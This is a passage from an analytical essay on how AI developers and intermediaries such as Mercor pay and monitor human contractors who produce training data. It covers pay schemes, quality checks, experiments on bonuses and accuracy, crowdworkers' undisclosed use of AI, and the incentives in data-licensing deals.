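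Gross revenue includes what Mercor pays the people who do the work. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's report, puts their share at about two-thirds, or roughly $410 million in six months. Later figures are consistent with that share. *The work of helping AI destroy work* (The Star, 2026) reports that Mercor was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day in August, an average of at least $133 each. At that rate, it would pay them almost $1.5 billion a year. Sacra, a research firm, estimates that Mercor's revenue was running at $2 billion a year in June and $3 billion by the end of October. Two-thirds of these amounts would be $1.3 billion and $2 billion.

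Many more people want this work than get it on any given day. Mercor's network has over five million experts, according to Foody (2026) in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, which announced a $750 million investment that valued the company at $20 billion. If the August figure still roughly holds, fewer than 1% of those experts earn anything on a typical day.

### What developers buy

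Some contractors rate model answers or write expert answers for models to learn from. Others write rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading answers. Cox (2026) used leaked documents to report in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that people also read ChatGPT users' real prompts, some of them sensitive, to help improve OpenAI's models.

Developers also buy simulated workplaces. In 2026 Mercor acquired Deeptune, whose team had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for AI agents to practise in. 茄子 notes that some researchers think such simulations could replace part of the human feedback. But people still have to write the tasks and decide what counts as success.

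The customers are becoming more varied too. Foody mentions Fortune 500 companies and developers of open models, and The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor hopes to sell to Chinese model developers. Mercor's competitors include Scale AI, Surge AI and Handshake AI.

Advertised pay varies widely by profession and platform. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, lists advertised hourly rates of $400 for civil rights attorneys, $170 for condensed matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares platforms on roles open to US residents. On 4 December 2026, the median advertised rate for work in law, medicine and finance was $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. In a typical category, the best-paying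 platform offered 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one. The categories are broad, so some of the gap probably reflects differences in the work, and an advertised rate doesn't show how many hours a contractor will get.

### Paying by the hour, by the task or by rank

Hourly contracts are the most common kind at Mercor. Contractors receive their hourly rate whatever the quality of their work, although they can lose future projects if it is poor. This arrangement is close to the flat fee of the basic model and has the same weakness. Hourly pay removes the temptation to rush but rewards working slowly, and the weekly cap on hours only limits how much slow work can cost.

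For some projects, especially those involving rubrics, Mercor instead pays a fixed sum for a set of items once it has approved all of them, and nothing for a partly finished set. Projects can also switch between hourly pay and a rate per task. Contractors on either kind of task-based pay gain nothing by working slowly, but they may rush. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of research on annotation, finds that flat rates encourage speed over accuracy and leave careful annotators with very low hourly earnings. Contractors who need approval also have no financial reason to do better work than the reviewer demands, so the buyer also depends on the reviewer's effort, which the buyer can't observe.

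A few research projects publish their exact pay formulas. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a test of language models in many languages, let contributors choose between co-authorship and money. Those who chose money earned $0.50 to $0.70 per question-answer pair, with a higher rate for larger contributions and small bonuses for extra processing work and for covering more subjects. Because the higher rate applied to the whole contribution, someone covering one or two subjects would earn $262.50 for 500 questions and $315.63 for 501. A contributor with 480 good questions had a strong reason to find 21 more of any quality. The formula does not depend on whether the answers are correct, so the project had to check that separately.

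*OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a set of office tasks for testing AI agents, tied pay to quality. Two annotators received each task, an expert checked the results, and annotators had to revise anything that failed. Each day, among those whose work passed, the top quarter received 1.5 times their base salary and the next quarter 1.25 times, so the average for this group was about 1.19 times the base. The ranking was meant to encourage efficient work so that the project could measure how long the tasks take people.

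The expert's check discouraged careless haste, but annotators had little reason to improve work that had already passed. Because the bonuses were based on rank, they also would not have revealed a general slowdown. If all the annotators had taken twice as long, the same number would still have received bonuses, and the project would have recorded times that were too long.

#### Losing the work

The main penalty for poor work on an hourly contract is losing the contract. At Mercor, a reviewer or project lead first gives feedback and the contractor corrects the work. If it still isn't good enough, Mercor may end the assignment, but it pays for the hours already worked. This puts pressure on contractors who repeatedly make visible mistakes, but does little about careless work that looks careful.

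The threat of removal also works only if contractors know what standard they have to meet. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* lists unclear evaluation metrics and loss of access to work among the problems of US data workers. Contractors who don't know what leads to removal may put effort into the wrong things, or not think the effort worthwhile.

### Checking the work

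Buyers combine several checks, each of which misses some kinds of carelessness:

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer reads the finished work | Visible errors and ignored instructions | Errors that take as much effort to find as the original task |
| Hidden questions with known answers | Random answers and inattention | Answers copied from a model that can pass the test |
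| Two people do the same task | Mistakes that only one of them makes | Mistakes they share |
| Software monitors the screen | Idle time and unrelated activity | Inattention, or help from AI on another device |

Monitoring is meant to make hidden effort visible. Mercor uses a program called Insightful, which records working time and takes a few screenshots an hour while a contractor's timer is running. Mercor also checks for shared accounts, work by someone other than the person it hired, and prohibited AI tools. Since July 2026 it has blocked sign-ins through virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location. Violations can lead to lower or reversed payments, removal from projects or suspension from the platform.

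Mercor says a person always reviews the evidence before the company withholds pay. It doesn't pay for idle time or for "garbage data with no effort", but it does pay for hours honestly worked, even if the work was poor. The monitoring therefore makes it harder to bill for time not worked, but it doesn't show how carefully somebody read a difficult answer.

### Experiments on pay and accuracy

In 2009, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts published an early experiment on whether higher pay improves work on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They varied the pay for putting images in order and solving word puzzles. Higher pay led people to complete more tasks, but not more accurately. Better-paid workers also thought their work was worth more, so the higher pay apparently didn't motivate them more. Paying for completed batches led to better work at lower cost than paying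 for each item.

Chien-Ju Ho, Aleksandrs Slivkins, Siddharth Suri and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan tested bonuses for quality on the same marketplace in 2015. The bonuses improved work only when they were large enough for workers to care about and more effort could produce a better result. The exact standard for earning the bonus mattered less. The experiments also suggested that even a flat fee can provide some incentive, because workers expect buyers to reject very poor work and not pay for it.

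In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment with 2,784 people on Prolific. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that supposedly came from an AI system, and had to decide whether the figure was right. The researchers measured accuracy against existing answers from experts. Everyone received £1.95, and a randomly chosen half also learned that the most accurate 10% would get another £0.75.

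The bonus did not improve accuracy, but it was a weak incentive because an average participant could expect only 7.5 pence from it. Beck and colleagues measured accuracy on the last seven tables. If winning required seven correct answers and the tables were equally difficult, a person who improved from 67% to 75% accuracy would raise their chance of winning from about 6% to 13%, which is worth roughly 5 pence. The experiment is good evidence against small prizes for a few winners, but much weaker evidence about a substantial bonus that everyone could earn.

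Beck and colleagues also suspect that many participants were already doing their best. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for counting emissions. Training would probably help more than a bonus with the second kind.

The participants rejected fewer figures when they had to do the extra work of typing in a correction for each one they rejected. Overall accuracy didn't fall, because they also rejected fewer correct figures.

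The results also show that hours are an imperfect measure of care, so a buyer who verifies every hour may still know little about the quality of the data. Total time on the task had almost no correlation with accuracy. After Beck and colleagues adjusted for other differences between participants, those who took longer were more accurate, but this doesn't show that the extra time caused the difference.

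### How often annotators submit AI-written work

Mercor bans undisclosed use of AI for substantive work. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026) reports that internal project rules prohibit ChatGPT, the writing assistant Grammarly and AI detectors. The detector ban may be meant to stop contractors from pasting confidential text into outside tools. The firings at OpenAI show that some contractors break these rules, but not how many.

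Most estimates of workers' AI use come from academic studies on public platforms. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, cite a 2023 estimate by Veniamin Veselovsky and others that 30–40% of crowdworkers used language models to produce text. They also cite a 2025 study by Simone Zhang and others in which 34% of participants on Prolific said they used language models to answer open-ended questions. Self-reports could be too low because people may not admit to using AI. Neither figure necessarily applies to expert contractors whose screens are monitored.

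In an experiment with a summarising task, Veselovsky and his co-authors estimated that about 30% of workers used a language model when nobody told them not to. Asking workers not to use one and disabling copy and paste cut this share by about half. The AI-assisted summaries were good but more alike, and workers who had been asked to avoid AI left out more of the essential information. A buyer might therefore prefer AI-assisted summaries for their accuracy, but not if the aim is to learn what people would write on their own.

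Velutharambath and colleagues also surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed AI-written ones. This figure doesn't measure how many workers used AI. Some of the other 56 researchers may have missed AI-written answers, since 60% of those with more than five years' experience had noticed them. Nine of the 155 respondents admitted using AI to answer parts of the survey.

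Of the 44 researchers who noticed AI-written answers, 31 had taken precautions, usually a warning or an attention check. Most identified the answers by signs such as an AI-like style or unusually fast responses, and 14 became suspicious because several workers gave very similar answers. Under a peer-comparison payment, those workers would have earned more for giving similar answers.

The researchers often responded mildly. Seventeen rejected the submissions, but 13 took no action against anyone. They had reason to be cautious, since Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet reliably tell AI-assisted answers from human ones. If honest workers can also lose pay over a false suspicion, a stricter penalty deters cheating but also makes honest work less attractive.

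### Licences for existing archives

Developers also license existing articles, pictures and online discussions. Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026) collected 73 publicly reported deals for *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*. News accounted for 26 of them, and OpenAI was the buyer in 24. In 57 deals, the parties disclosed no amount. The disclosed payments totaled at least $677.3 million and went mostly to companies that own large collections.

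Only six of the 73 deals mention sharing revenue with the people who made the material, and only one of those gives an amount, $2,500. Other deals may include undisclosed revenue-sharing terms. But Reddit, for example, had earned $203 million from data licences by early 2024 and paid nothing to the volunteers who wrote the posts.

AI developers often pay for data in a lump sum. Jia and colleagues argue that once the original suppliers have been paid, they have no financial stake in keeping the data accurate or maintaining records of consent. Suppose a publisher could correct its archive for $1 million, and the corrections would be worth $3 million to the AI firm. If the fee is already fixed, the publisher gains nothing from making them.

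Revenue sharing would change this only if the publisher's share were large. With a 10% share, the corrections would earn the publisher $300,000, far less than they cost. It would need more than a third of the revenue to cover that cost. If 1,000 writers split the 10% equally, each would have even less incentive, because a writer whose own corrections add $3,000 of value would receive 30 cents for them. Revenue sharing may be fairer to contributors, but it encourages careful work only if their pay depends on their own contributions.

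The effect of a fixed fee also depends on what the buyer is getting. It can't worsen existing articles, and a publisher still has to keep future ones accurate to satisfy its readers. A fixed fee gives a publisher the least reason to do work that mainly benefits the AI firm, such as adding labels, removing duplicates or correcting old records. A publisher that expects to negotiate another licence has some reason to do this work, provided the buyer will notice the improvement and pay for it. News Corp's licence, worth about $250 million, runs for five years, so the wait for that negotiation is long.

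### Why formulas are rare

None of the commercial contracts described here uses a scoring rule or pays people based on how close their answers are to their colleagues'. There are several possible theoretical reasons for this, some better supported by evidence than others.

One possible reason AI developers don't use payment formulas is that workers dislike risk. The peer-comparison payment in the four-worker example would leave about 19% of careful workers owing money, and few people would accept such terms. This explanation is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Some people do accept Mercor's fixed-price contracts, under which they risk finishing part of a job and earning nothing. Most of these jobs are due within seven days, though, so a contractor has less to lose than on a long project.

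Labour law is a weaker explanation. Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025) describes a proposed class action in California alleging that Surge AI misclassified annotators as independent contractors and so denied them protections such as the minimum wage and overtime. *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit* (Morse, 2026) reports on a similar case against Mercor, which wants to move the dispute to arbitration.

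If courts decide that annotators are employees, minimum-wage law will limit how far a formula can reduce their pay, but this can't explain why companies that treat them as contractors avoid formulas now. In the United States, workers paid by the job generally look more like contractors than workers who are closely supervised and paid by the hour. A company worried about lawsuits over annotators' status would have some reason to pay for results instead of hours.

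The evidence better supports the idea that the quality of expert work is hard to reduce to one number. Bonuses are common in research where an answer is clearly right or wrong. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) reviewed 97 papers on people making decisions with AI and found that 52 mentioned a bonus, most often one based on performance. In one experiment, participants earned £0.50 for each correct answer. Much commissioned work has no answer key, and even experts often disagree about which of two answers is better. *Counting on Consensus* also finds that bonuses work better when the criteria are clear. But these experiments involve small sums, so workers' dislike of risk may still be part of the explanation.

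Repeat business also has good support, at least as a substitute that companies use. Mercor's terms make future work depend on present quality, and many people are waiting for a place. Suppose a contractor earns $800 a week more from a project than from their next-best job, and could save effort worth $400 a week by being careless. If ten weeks of work remain after this one, a 5% chance of being caught and removed this week is enough to make carelessness unprofitable. If only one week remains after this one, the chance has to be 50%, and in the last week of the last project the threat of removal has no effect.

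This arrangement avoids fines and doesn't require an exact measure of quality. Mercor's terms show that the threat exists, but they don't show whether it produces the right amount of effort. Contractors also have less reason to protect their reputation if they think they'll lose the work anyway. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes even highly qualified contractors as expendable.

An intermediary's contracts with its clients may also affect how it pays contractors. According to People Managing People's promotional account of Mercor's use of Insightful, clients pay Mercor by the hour and Mercor pays its contractors accordingly. A pay formula that made each hour's work more accurate would bring Mercor no extra revenue until clients noticed and ordered more hours or paid a higher rate. An AI developer that wants its contractors to earn more for accurate work may first have to pay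 the intermediary for accuracy.
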